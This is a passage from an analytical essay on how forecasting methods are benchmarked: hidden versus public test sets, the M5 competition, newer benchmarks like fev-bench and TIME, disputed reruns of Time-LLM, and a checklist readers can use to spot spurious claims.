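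### The value of hidden test data

M5 also shows how much hindsight can improve apparent results. Each team could submit many sets of forecasts but had to choose one for the final score before seeing the test values. The 415 successful teams are those whose chosen forecasts beat exponential smoothing. If the organisers had counted each team's best submission instead, there would have been 672, or 62 per cent more. An author who uses a public test set can choose the best forecasts after seeing the scores, and may do so without intending to mislead.

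Luck can still affect the ranking when the test data are hidden. M5 had a single test period of 28 days, and the winner's error was only 1.5 per cent below the runner-up's. Kolassa adds that competitions reward risky forecasts, because a team that gains nothing from finishing 20th instead of 50th may as well take a risk to reach a top place. If thousands of teams do this, a few will succeed by chance. He does not think this explains the repeated success of methods such as LightGBM, since so many of the leading teams used them. M5 is therefore much better evidence for this type of method than for the winning entry.

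The protection also ends when the competition is over and the organisers publish the test values, because researchers can then tune new methods on them as on any other public dataset. By 2018, the M3 test values had been public for many years, so researchers could select methods that had done well on them, as the complaint described.

### A shared benchmark with doubtful results

The long-horizon benchmark shows that common data and measures are not enough. The table compares it with M5 at each step of an evaluation.

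| Step | M5 | Long-horizon benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Hidden until the end | Public from the start |
| Baselines | 24, run by the organisers | Each author chooses |
| Tuning | Each team tunes its own method | Authors tune their own method and rerun or copy the others |
| Forecasting several steps ahead | Free choice | Free choice |
| Error measure | RMSSE, announced in advance | MSE and MAE |
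| Averaging | Fixed weights | Authors choose which datasets and averages to stress |
| Statistical test | Organisers compared the top 50 with the benchmark | Usually none |

The two routines measure similar things, but different people control the comparison. Every method in M5 had a team that wanted it to win, whereas in a paper on the long-horizon benchmark, usually only the new method does. The authors also choose which rival methods to include and can see the test scores throughout.

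Sharing software can even spread mistakes, such as the skipped test windows in Informer's code, and it can make some comparisons harder. Qiu and colleagues found that the two best-known programs for the long-horizon benchmark could not run statistical methods, and that no existing benchmark for data with many variables had evaluated any. The standard software therefore contributed to the omission of classical baselines, because a researcher who used it would have had to do extra work to include ARIMA.

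But the shared benchmark also made spurious results much easier to find. Because everyone used the same exchange rates and the same split, Hewamalage and colleagues could compare the naive forecast's errors with those published for Autoformer, and Zeng and colleagues could test their linear models against several transformers at once. Makridakis and colleagues could not make such a comparison with the stock-price article that prompted their study. A common benchmark may therefore be more useful for exposing spurious results than for preventing them.

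Exposing the problem has had limited effect so far. Saqur and colleagues complain that in 2025 researchers were still applying transformers and very large models to these datasets, almost always without suitable simple baselines.

### Too narrow a standard

Someone who accepts the 2022 argument can reply that the long-horizon benchmark was never a proper standard. But if every standard that allows spurious results counts as improper, no evidence could contradict the claim that standards prevent them. The reply is useful only if it identifies specific defects that a better benchmark could correct.

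Saqur and colleagues identify one in the data. The stable cycles that they noted in the ETT series are common to most of the datasets. A series with such a cycle is roughly the sum of two parts:

X(t) = P(t) + T(t), where P(t) = P(t + w)

Here P repeats every w steps and T is the slower trend. Once a model has captured P, it only has to learn T, which a very small model can do. This explains how SparseTSF, with fewer than a thousand parameters, can compete with far larger networks. Saqur and colleagues want researchers to replace or extend the datasets with series that have sudden breaks, changing volatility or shifting relationships.

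Their description fits electricity, traffic and weather well but not exchange rates. Narrow data alone do not make a result spurious. If a method forecasts traffic better than its rivals, the result is valid for traffic. The claim becomes spurious when a paper presents it as a general advance or omits a simple method that would have done as well.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that the problem is a "metric monoculture", in which researchers try to lower the average MSE or MAE instead of serving the purpose of forecasting. They illustrate this with three unnamed methods from 2025, whose MSEs on ETTm1 at 96 steps are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. The long-window autoregression described earlier has an MSE of 0.299 on the same task. The missing baseline therefore matters more than the gaps between the three methods, and measuring error was not the problem in this case.

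Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose judging forecasts by how close they are to the actual values, how well they preserve structure such as trends and seasons, and how useful they are for decisions. In their example, a model that deliberately smooths over isolated outliers has a higher squared error, but an analyst interested in the trend may prefer it. They also suggest showing how errors vary from one test window to the next, which would reveal whether a few unusual windows determine the average.

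Looking at separate windows is sensible and takes little extra work. Adding more qualities to the evaluation is riskier, because an author whose method has a poor MSE could then point out that it preserves the trend well. This would give authors more of the freedom that produces spurious results, unless they had to name the relevant quality before running the test.

### What the newer benchmarks fix

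Several groups have since built larger benchmarks, each meant to correct faults in earlier ones. The sizes in the table come from *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), except for TIME, whose number of tasks comes from Qiao and colleagues. A task is a dataset with a particular forecast horizon and set of rules.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Tasks | Main things fixed | Main things left open |
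|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon benchmark | 9 | 36 | Data, horizons, MSE and MAE | Baselines, tuning, tests of significance |
| Monash (2021) | 42 | 42 | A varied collection of single series | Its software does not suit deep networks |
| TFB (2024) | 41 | 116 | The same software for classical and neural methods | No naive forecast, no tests of significance |
| GIFT-Eval (2024) | 55 | 97 | Wide coverage, horizons that depend on the sampling interval | Developers report their own training data |
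| fev-bench (2025) | 96 | 100 | Rolling origins, scaled errors, a naive baseline, uncertainty intervals | Developers report their own training data |
| TIME (2026) | 50 | 98 | Fresh data, horizons that suit each use | Later models may train on the data |

fev-bench goes furthest towards a complete procedure. Shchur and colleagues score each model from up to 20 forecast origins per task, depending on the size of the dataset. They divide its error by that of the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks. The skill score is 1 minus this mean. A model with 80 per cent of the baseline's error on one task and 45 per cent on another has a mean ratio of √(0.8 × 0.45) = 0.6, and therefore a skill score of 40 per cent.

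Shchur and colleagues treat any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01, so that one perfect forecast can't reduce the geometric mean to zero. With 100 tasks, a perfect forecast on one of them then lowers the mean ratio by at most about 4.5 per cent compared with matching the baseline. If a model crashes on a task, they give it the baseline's error. This is practical, but it means a model scores better by crashing than by forecasting worse than the seasonal naive baseline.

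They also account for chance by drawing 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculating how often one model beats another. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. With 100 tasks, a model has to win about 60 for the whole range to lie above one half. In the earlier example, a method that was truly better on 70 per cent of datasets had only a 16 per cent chance of showing a significant advantage when tested on 14 datasets. On 100 independent tasks, its chance would be about 98 per cent.

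The tasks are not fully independent, and the mix of subjects affects the rankings. Of fev-bench's 96 datasets, 26 are about energy and 20 about cloud computing. Of TIME's 50, four are about energy and three about cloud computing, while 30 are about nature or economics. A model that is especially good at energy data would probably rank higher on fev-bench than on TIME, even if the organisers of both followed the same procedure. The intervals show how a ranking might change with a different draw of similar tasks, but not with a different mix.

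Qiao and colleagues put more effort into the data. They collected datasets that other benchmarks had rarely or never used, and ran automatic checks for gaps, errors and duplicate variables before people reviewed the results. They also dropped fixed horizons such as 720 steps, which may suit hourly data but be pointless for daily data. Instead, they chose horizons for each dataset based on what its users would need. Language models helped, so the choices are not purely expert judgements.

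One of their checks removes series that look like pure noise. This keeps meaningless tasks out of the ranking, but it also removes a useful test, because a good model should predict the average for such series. Two members of the team work for Datadog, whose model Toto is one of the 12 ranked. The team discloses this and has made its code public, but competitions normally keep organisers and entrants separate.

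### Foundation models on the newer benchmarks

Shchur and colleagues write that pre-trained models often outperform traditional methods, citing GIFT-Eval. They also find that most of these models lose accuracy by ignoring covariates, which are extra information such as prices or promotions. Covariates are included in 46 of fev-bench's 100 tasks, but in none of the earlier general benchmarks in their comparison.

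The advantage of foundation models over classical methods is less clear on particular kinds of data. In the comparisons described earlier, the best foundation model was only slightly ahead on the standard datasets, and none beat the seasonal naive forecast on cloud-computing data, but several did well on Field Nation's individual customers. The evidence supports an average advantage across broad collections of data, but it doesn't show that a foundation model will beat a well-chosen classical method on a given series.

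New benchmarks also continue to upset earlier rankings. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* introduces TimesX, a benchmark for models that read text alongside the numbers. Many approaches that had done well on existing benchmarks did poorly on it, while simple combinations of forecasts that used the text could beat strong baselines. According to Qiao and colleagues, progress on GIFT-Eval has visibly slowed, which could mean that models are approaching the limit of how well those data can be predicted.

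Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that all these benchmarks share a more basic fault, which is that they measure average error under ordinary conditions. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating while disabling power plants and sensors. Models that had done well in tests failed when operators most needed them. Zhao and colleagues propose altering test data in controlled ways, such as adding a heat wave of a chosen strength or slow sensor drift, and reporting how the error grows with the severity of the disturbance.

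They present this partly as a defence against models that have already seen the test data, since no model could have seen the altered version. The defence is incomplete. If the evaluator alters only the inputs, the original answers still count as correct, and a model that has memorised the series might reproduce them. If the evaluator also alters the answers, the new ones depend on assumptions about how a heat wave affects demand, and a model may score well because it has the same assumptions built in. Stress tests could reveal weaknesses that average scores hide, but they would be a poor replacement for real test values.

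Zhao and colleagues are right, however, that private test sets and cut-off dates offer only temporary protection, because later models can be trained on the data once it is released. Organisers could avoid this by regularly collecting new forecasts before the values exist. The results would arrive slowly, since a forecast 720 days ahead would take about two years to score.

### One protocol or several

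A single protocol for all papers would leave authors the least freedom. Qiu and colleagues compare the situation with image recognition, where the ImageNet dataset became a standard for judging new methods and helped the field advance. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a photograph has the same correct label in every laboratory, whereas the best forecast for a shop depends on the error measure, and a sensible horizon depends on how the shop will use the forecast. The long-horizon benchmark came close to being a single protocol, and its fixed horizons are among its most criticised features.

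Saqur and colleagues therefore want separate evaluations for different types of series, with baselines that suit each type. The flow charts of Hewamalage and colleagues follow the same principle. Evaluations on exchange rates would have to include the naive forecast, and evaluations on traffic would have to include a method that can represent weekly cycles, so it would be harder to leave out the most obvious baselines.

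Dividing the data by type makes real advantages harder to detect and spurious ones more likely. Saqur and colleagues illustrate six types, including seasonal series, random walks and series with sudden breaks. Splitting 100 tasks evenly among six types leaves about 17 for each. Under the sign test, a method would need to win at least 13 of those 17 to show a significant advantage on one type. A method that is truly better on 70 per cent of tasks would do so only 39 per cent of the time. If a new method were no better than its rival on any type, it would still have about a 14 per cent chance of a significant win on at least one. An author could then present it as especially good for that type.

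The author might also decide after the test which type a series belongs to. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by calculating features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and grouping series whose features match. Such rules would make separate protocols much harder to abuse. Saqur and colleagues do not go into such detail in their preprint, and at one point they postpone discussing counterarguments until their sources are final.

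Moretti and colleagues argue that a benchmark should show which design works best in a given situation and help researchers build better ones. Ranking complete programs does not achieve this, whether under one protocol or several, because the programs differ in many ways at once. The winner of M5, for example, combined decision trees, extra inputs, a suitable loss and an average of several models, and its final score does not show how much each contributed.

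Their model card lists four aspects of a method for authors to describe: whether it has one set of parameters for all series, separate sets for each, or a mixture; how it prepares the data and uses outside information; how it processes past values; and how it relates different series to one another. The earlier experiments with TimeMixer and iTransformer showed that differences in the less visible aspects can account for a lead that readers would credit to the architecture.

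The card addresses a different error from the one Hewamalage and colleagues describe. A paper can correctly report that its method is more accurate but give the wrong reason. By the definition used here, only the explanation is then spurious, not the claim of superiority. Both errors waste effort, because other researchers may copy the wrong component. A card would not have revealed that the naive forecast beats Autoformer on exchange rates, so it can supplement a common evaluation procedure but not replace one.

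### Fixing the procedure and leaving the measure open

Much of the disagreement about standards concerns the error measure. A standard could let that measure vary and still require everyone to avoid using future values, include a naive forecast and tune every method. These rules do not depend on whether the user cares about the mean, the median or the cost of running out of stock.

M5 shows how this can work. Its organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, including for products that sell nothing on most days, so they chose a measure based on squared errors rather than absolute ones. They weighted products by sales value because a retailer loses more from errors on expensive, popular goods. Other organisers could reasonably have chosen differently. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the teams on each series and averaged the ranks without weights, the team in eighth place came first and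 the winner fell to 13th. The result was still fair because every team knew the measure before starting and could train its models for it.

Shchur and colleagues likewise treat the measure as part of a task's definition, along with the horizon and the forecast origins. They warn against combining conflicting measures in one task, because it would be unclear what the forecaster should aim for. A hospital and a retailer could therefore follow the same procedure but use different measures.

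This leaves room for abuse only if authors can choose the measure after seeing the results. Competition organisers prevent that by publishing the scoring rule in advance. An ordinary paper has no organiser to do this, and its reviewers see only the final results table. They could ask for a measure justified by the intended use, or for one that an existing benchmark already uses with the same data, but they cannot tell how many other measures the author tried first.

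## What it costs newcomers and research

Newcomers to forecasting know even less than reviewers about how the results in a table were produced. Hewamalage and colleagues claim that newcomers cannot tell good methods from bad ones and that research suffers as a result, but they did not test either claim. Later studies show that the literature confuses even specialists, but they provide much less evidence about the harm this confusion causes.

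### Conflicting advice

Suppose a newcomer wants to forecast the hourly electricity use of several hundred buildings. The papers that introduced the leading models are little help, because several of them report that their own model did best in most tests. PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5 per cent of its tests, and TimeXer in 85.7 per cent. Comparisons by researchers with no model to promote also disagree with one another.

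| Study | Advice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TSLib | Transformers, particularly iTransformer and PatchTST | Average MSE over datasets |
| BasicTS+ | Transformers for clear, stable patterns, linear models for other data | Forecasts 336 steps ahead |
| TFB | Transformers for marked seasonality, linear models for trends and shifts | Forecasts 96 steps ahead |
| Saqur and colleagues | Simple linear models for strong, stable cycles | The four ETT datasets |
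| Brigato and colleagues | No reliable rule yet | 14 datasets |

Electricity use has a strong daily cycle, so the first three studies support using a transformer and the fourth supports autoregression. TSLib's ranking also depends on tuning. Brigato and colleagues report that PatchTST ranks first with searched settings (an MSE of 0.305, against 0.317 for iTransformer), while iTransformer ranks first with uniform settings (0.342, against 0.373 for PatchTST). N-BEATS, an older network that is not a transformer, ranks second both times, yet papers on the recent top-ranked models generally leave it out.

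Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Brigato and colleagues' objection to the BasicTS+ rule rests on PatchTST's narrow win over DLinear on exchange rates. PatchTST also won on their other dataset, pedestrian counts, but the rule predicts that result because the counts have a clear pattern.

They have better evidence against another common rule, that a model should relate the variables to one another only if the variables are strongly similar. They compared iTransformer, which relates the variables, with PatchTST, which does not, and found no connection between how similar the variables were and which model did better. The two models also differ in other ways, so this result weakens the rule but does not refute it.

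### One model with several sizes

Ait Yahia and colleagues found that published model sizes are also unreliable, which could mislead a newcomer who chooses the smallest model because they have little computing power. One of their examples is FITS, which converts the look-back window into frequencies, discards the high ones and applies a linear layer to the rest. One paper lists it with 462 parameters and another with 133,600, a 289-fold difference, for the same Electricity data and the same window of 720 steps.

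The smaller figure is for a horizon of 96 steps and the larger for 720. In the official code, the model has about 11,800 parameters at the shorter horizon and 21,000 at the longer one, so the horizon accounts for less than a twofold difference. A third paper gives 10,500 at 720 steps, half the figure from the code, because it counts each complex weight as one parameter instead of two real numbers. Other papers may have used a different frequency cut-off or separate weights for each variable, but they do not report these settings.

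These discrepancies do not overturn the main claim about small models. Even at the highest plausible counts, Ait Yahia and colleagues found that the smallest types of model were at least 75 times smaller than the transformers. But comparisons among the small models are much less certain. The researchers could not determine which version of PhaseFormer, one of the small models, had produced its published accuracy on Traffic, and the candidates differ in size by a factor of about 240.

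Different names can also hide similar models. DLinear splits the look-back window x into a smooth trend Mx, where M is a moving average, and a remainder x − Mx. It applies one linear layer to each part and adds the results:

W₁(x − Mx) + W₂Mx = (W₁ + (W₂ − W₁)M)x

The right-hand side is a single linear layer. With a window and horizon of 720 steps, DLinear has 1,038,240 parameters, but a plain linear layer with 519,120 can produce all the same forecasts. The split may still affect training. Ait Yahia and colleagues also cite a result by Toner and Darlow that DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS are all equivalent to linear regression on suitably extended inputs.

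This makes it plausible that newcomers choose poor methods, but nobody seems to have tested it. A researcher could give newcomers and specialists the same set of papers, ask which method will do best on new data, and compare the two groups' answers. The specialists might not do much better, since they wrote the conflicting advice.

### Time-LLM and its reruns

Newcomers often judge a method by how often its paper is cited, which conference accepted it and whether the code is public. Time-LLM did well on all three, but its results are still disputed.

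*Time-LLM* (Jin et al., 2024) proposed forecasting with a language model trained on text. The method cuts the look-back window into segments, expresses each one using the language model's existing word representations, and adds a written description of the data. The language model stays unchanged, and only the layers before and after it learn from the time series. Jin et al. reported that the method outperformed the best specialised forecasting models.

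ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. By December 2024, 1,586 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Saqur and colleagues say the paper has over 500 citations.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) reran the method with the original code and settings. The table shows MSEs averaged over the four usual horizons. The last column averages the autoregression results that Saqur and colleagues report.

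| Dataset | Time-LLM, published | Time-LLM, rerun | Rerun without the language model | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.396 |
| ETTh2 | 0.334 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| ETTm1 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.255 |

Time-LLM beats autoregression on three of the four datasets in the published figures. In the rerun of the same program, autoregression wins on three and is practically level on the fourth. Whether readers conclude that Time-LLM, with 6.6 billion parameters, has any advantage over autoregression, with a few hundred, therefore depends on which set of results they use.

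The rerun also had higher MSEs on the other four datasets that Jin et al. used. The increase was 41 per cent on Illness and between 2 and 9 per cent on the other seven. Tan and colleagues write that they "successfully reproduce" the original results, which is hard to reconcile with the Illness figure. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, because they reran two similar methods, CALF and OneFitsAll, in the same study. Their MSEs for CALF were within 1 per cent of the published ones, and those for OneFitsAll were lower than published on five of eight datasets.

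Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they reran Time-LLM on two ETTh1 tasks. They got MSEs of 0.405 and 0.431, compared with published values of 0.362 and 0.398. They left Time-LLM out of their comparison and lacked the computing power for a fuller rerun. *Teaching Time Series to See and Speak* (2025) reports that some baselines for short-term forecasting have different scores in the Time-LLM paper than in their own papers. TimesNet, for example, scores worse in the Time-LLM paper.

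Jin et al. could reply that the reruns did not match their conditions exactly. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) notes that the original training used eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Its own rerun reduced the batch size from 24 to 6 to fit the available memory, which can affect accuracy. Jin et al. do not appear to have answered the reruns publicly. The news on their project page in late 2024 covered a company's adoption of Time-LLM for solar, wind and weather forecasting, but not the dispute.

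### How the method stayed in use

CALF, which also builds on a language model, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. According to Saqur and colleagues, CALF used Time-LLM as a baseline and reused Time-LLM's code and experimental set-up to keep the evaluation consistent. That code was itself adapted from TSLib and OneFitsAll. Nixtla, a forecasting software company, includes Time-LLM in its NeuralForecast library.

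The rerun closely matched CALF's results, so the reuse did not make them irreproducible. They are weak because CALF's published MSEs on the four ETT datasets (0.432, 0.349, 0.395 and 0.281) are all higher than those of autoregression. The comparison is rough because the look-back windows may differ, but a reader of the CALF paper would want to know about it.

Some researchers did take the dispute into account. *Teaching Time Series to See and Speak* keeps Time-LLM as a baseline but, for long horizons, uses the scores from Tan and colleagues' rerun. This is a sensible compromise, since leaving out a well-known method might look like cherry-picking.

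The case shows why the usual signs of quality are weak evidence. Citation counts include citations by critics, and most people who cite a method never run it. Conference acceptance didn't resolve the dispute either, because NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted the critique by Tan and colleagues in the same year and made it a "spotlight" paper. Public code made the reruns possible, but it helps only people who have the hardware to run it.

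### Forecasting without the language model

Tan and colleagues tested whether the language model contributes anything to Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll by building three simpler versions of each method. One version passes the inputs straight to the final layer. The other two replace the language model with either a single attention layer, which relates the parts of the input to one another, or a single transformer block. The researchers trained each version on 13 datasets and compared MAE and MSE, which gives 26 comparisons per method.

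At least one simpler version beat the original in 26 of 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts make the simpler versions look better than they are, because the original has to beat all three of them to win a comparison. If all four versions were equally good, at least one simpler version would beat the original 75 per cent of the time, or in 19.5 of 26 comparisons. The result for OneFitsAll is therefore about what chance would produce.

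Counting only the version with no replacement for the language model gives a fairer picture. The remaining comparisons are ties.

| Method | Any simpler version better | Removal alone better | Removal alone worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 | 16 | 9 |
| CALF | 22 | 18 | 7 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 | 13 | 11 |

Removing the language model does not reliably make the forecasts better or worse. That undermines the case for including it, since it accounts for most of the computation. The evidence is stronger for Time-LLM, because the version with one transformer block beat the original in 19 comparisons and lost in five.

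Removing the language model shortens training by widely varying amounts. On the Weather data, with a horizon of 96 steps, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes (about 50 hours) to train with the language model and 1.9 minutes without it. Its average MSE over all horizons was 0.243 either way. Training time fell from 152 minutes to 16 for OneFitsAll, and from 12 to 2.3 for CALF. Tan and colleagues write that methods using language models need "orders of magnitude more compute", which is true of Time-LLM but not of CALF.

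They also tested whether pre-training on text was useful. They replaced CALF's pre-trained weights with random ones and trained the model from scratch. In a comparison of four set-ups on eight datasets, this version had the best score eight times and the original CALF three times. When they trained on only 10 per cent of the data, Time-LLM did about as well as the version without a language model. They took Time-LLM's scores for that test from its original paper, so if those scores are too good, its true performance was worse than this comparison suggests.

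Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input values, which should raise the error of a model that uses their order. On ETTh1, shuffling raised the error of Time-LLM by 52 per cent and that of the version without a language model by 56 per cent. On Illness, the increases were 99 and 77 per cent respectively. They conclude that the language models were no more sensitive to order than the simpler versions, but the Illness result for Time-LLM does not fit this conclusion.

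### Later evidence for language models

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built TFB, argue in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that the earlier tests were too small. Tan and colleagues had trained and tested on one dataset at a time. Qiu, Tong and colleagues trained a forecaster based on GPT-2, an early language model, on 55 datasets together, then tested it on ten of these and on seven others it had not seen.

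In the version that leaves the language model unchanged, as Time-LLM does, pre-trained weights gave lower error than random weights or no language model on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven unfamiliar ones. Using no language model gave the lowest error on the other five, and random weights did worse than no language model on every dataset.

A score of 6–4 is no evidence of a difference. A score of 6–1 is more promising, but two equally good methods would produce a result at least that lopsided one time in eight. In the version that also trains the language model, pre-trained weights came first on seven of ten and five of seven datasets. Qiu, Tong and colleagues say their findings "overturn prior negative assessments", which is too strong, because their results on familiar data are close to what Tan and colleagues found, and their results on unfamiliar data concern a question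 that the earlier study did not examine.

Their main comparison on unfamiliar data includes Time-LLM and several foundation models. Like earlier comparisons, it omits both autoregression and the naive forecast, although one of the seven datasets consists of NASDAQ stock data.

*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* provides further support for language models when data are scarce. It reports that the validation error of pre-trained models keeps falling long after that of randomly initialised ones has levelled off. This suggests that training on text can help in some settings, but it doesn't show that language models beat a good simple method. Someone with plenty of data from one source, like the newcomer with several hundred buildings, still has little reason to use a language model to forecast from numbers alone.

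### How to measure the waste

Waste is hard to measure because someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The table lists some possible measures.

| Cost | Possible measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading papers | Rerun a random sample of published comparisons and count the leads that disappear | Reruns of well-known models, which are not a random sample |
| Computing | Count the hours beyond what the cheapest equally accurate method needs | Individual cases |
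| Reviewers' time | Record the hours spent on papers whose claims later fail | Opinion only |
| Abandoned follow-up work | Ask researchers which projects they dropped because a method did not work as published | Opinion only |
| Slower progress | Compare the field with a similar one that has sounder evaluations | Opinion only |

Computing time is the easiest loss to measure. On the Weather data, the language model in Time-LLM added about 50 hours to a single training run without lowering the average MSE. The total depends on how many people repeated such runs, which can't be inferred from citations because many authors copy old scores instead of running the program. Ait Yahia and colleagues say that researchers rarely measure energy use.

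People can also disagree about which hours to count. Someone had to try language models on time series to find out whether they helped, so the first experiments were not wasted just because the answer was disappointing. The case is stronger for counting later runs by people who did not know about the critique, or who used the model only because reviewers expected it. The thousands of networks that Brigato and colleagues trained to check earlier claims count too, because poor evaluation prompted that work, though it also produced useful results.

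The time reviewers lose and the projects researchers abandon leave almost no public record. A student who spends six months trying to improve a method that never worked will probably not publish anything about it. Surveys could give a rough estimate of these losses, but respondents might blame the original paper for their own mistakes.

The claim about slower progress is the least certain. Moretti and colleagues also believe that current benchmarking slows the field, but neither they nor Hewamalage and colleagues estimate by how much. Doing so would require knowing what researchers would have discovered in the time they lost.

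### What the same research produced

Moretti and colleagues also say that progress is tangible in many applications, and some ideas from disputed papers have proved useful. One is to train a single set of weights on many series, so that with 321 electricity customers, each customer's record helps train the model for all the others. Leading M5 teams relied on this approach. Machine-learning researchers call it "channel independence", a term that PatchTST introduced. Forecasters had already studied it under another name, which suggests some duplicated effort.

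Another useful component is instance normalisation, which helps when a series has moved to a new level since training. The model subtracts the mean μ of the look-back window, divides by its standard deviation σ, makes a forecast f on this scale and then converts it back:

forecast = μ + σ × f

Suppose a shop sold about 20 units a day during training but has sold 90, 100 and 110 on the last three days. These three values have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 8.2, so after normalisation the network receives −1.2, 0 and 1.2, which are typical inputs for it. If it predicts 0.5, that converts back to a forecast of about 104 units. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite tests with SparseTSF in which normalisation mattered on the ETTh1 and ETTh2 datasets but had little effect on Electricity and Traffic.

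Failed claims have also led to better baselines. Tan and colleagues used their experiments to develop PAttn, a small model with one attention layer that, on the smaller datasets, forecasts about as well as the methods with language models. The success of linear models against transformers encouraged work on models with fewer than a thousand parameters. A fair estimate of waste would subtract the value of such by-products.

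### Checks for readers

Readers can partly protect themselves by checking for faults that have misled others. The first three checks below usually need only a results table and a few older papers. Others require the description of the experiments, and the check on test windows may mean reading the code. A paper that fails a check may still be right, but its claim needs other evidence.

| Check | A case where it matters |
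|---|---|
| Do the baselines include the naive forecast, and the seasonal naive forecast if the data have a cycle? | Autoformer's error on exchange rates was about twice that of the naive forecast |
| Can the classical baseline represent the cycle? | Informer's ARIMA baseline had no seasonal component |
| Are the baselines' scores close to their best published ones? | Tuning lowered DLinear's error on Weather by 15 per cent |
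| Did every method have the same tuning budget, inputs and choice of losses? | CMamba owed much of its lead to training on absolute error |
| Did the authors avoid using later values when they smoothed, decomposed or scaled the data? | Decomposing a whole wind-power record cut the error by 30 per cent |
| Could a pre-trained model have learned from the test data? | One traffic dataset appears to be in both TimesFM's training data and its test |
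| Does the error measure suit the data? | MAE can favour a forecast of zero for products that rarely sell |
| Does the lead hold on separate datasets and horizons? | One set of brain recordings produced nearly all of iTransformer's lead in average MSE |
| Do the authors give a good reason for leaving out common datasets? | A favourable choice of four datasets could put 46 per cent of methods first |
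| Is the lead larger than chance would produce? | iPatch had the best average rank of six models, but the differences were not significant |
| Does accuracy fall when the authors remove the new component? | Time-LLM did about as well without its language model |
| Does the program score every test window? | Skipping the last batch reversed the order of PatchTST and FEDformer |
| Has an independent team obtained similar results? | Five reruns of FiLM failed to match its published score on exchange rates |
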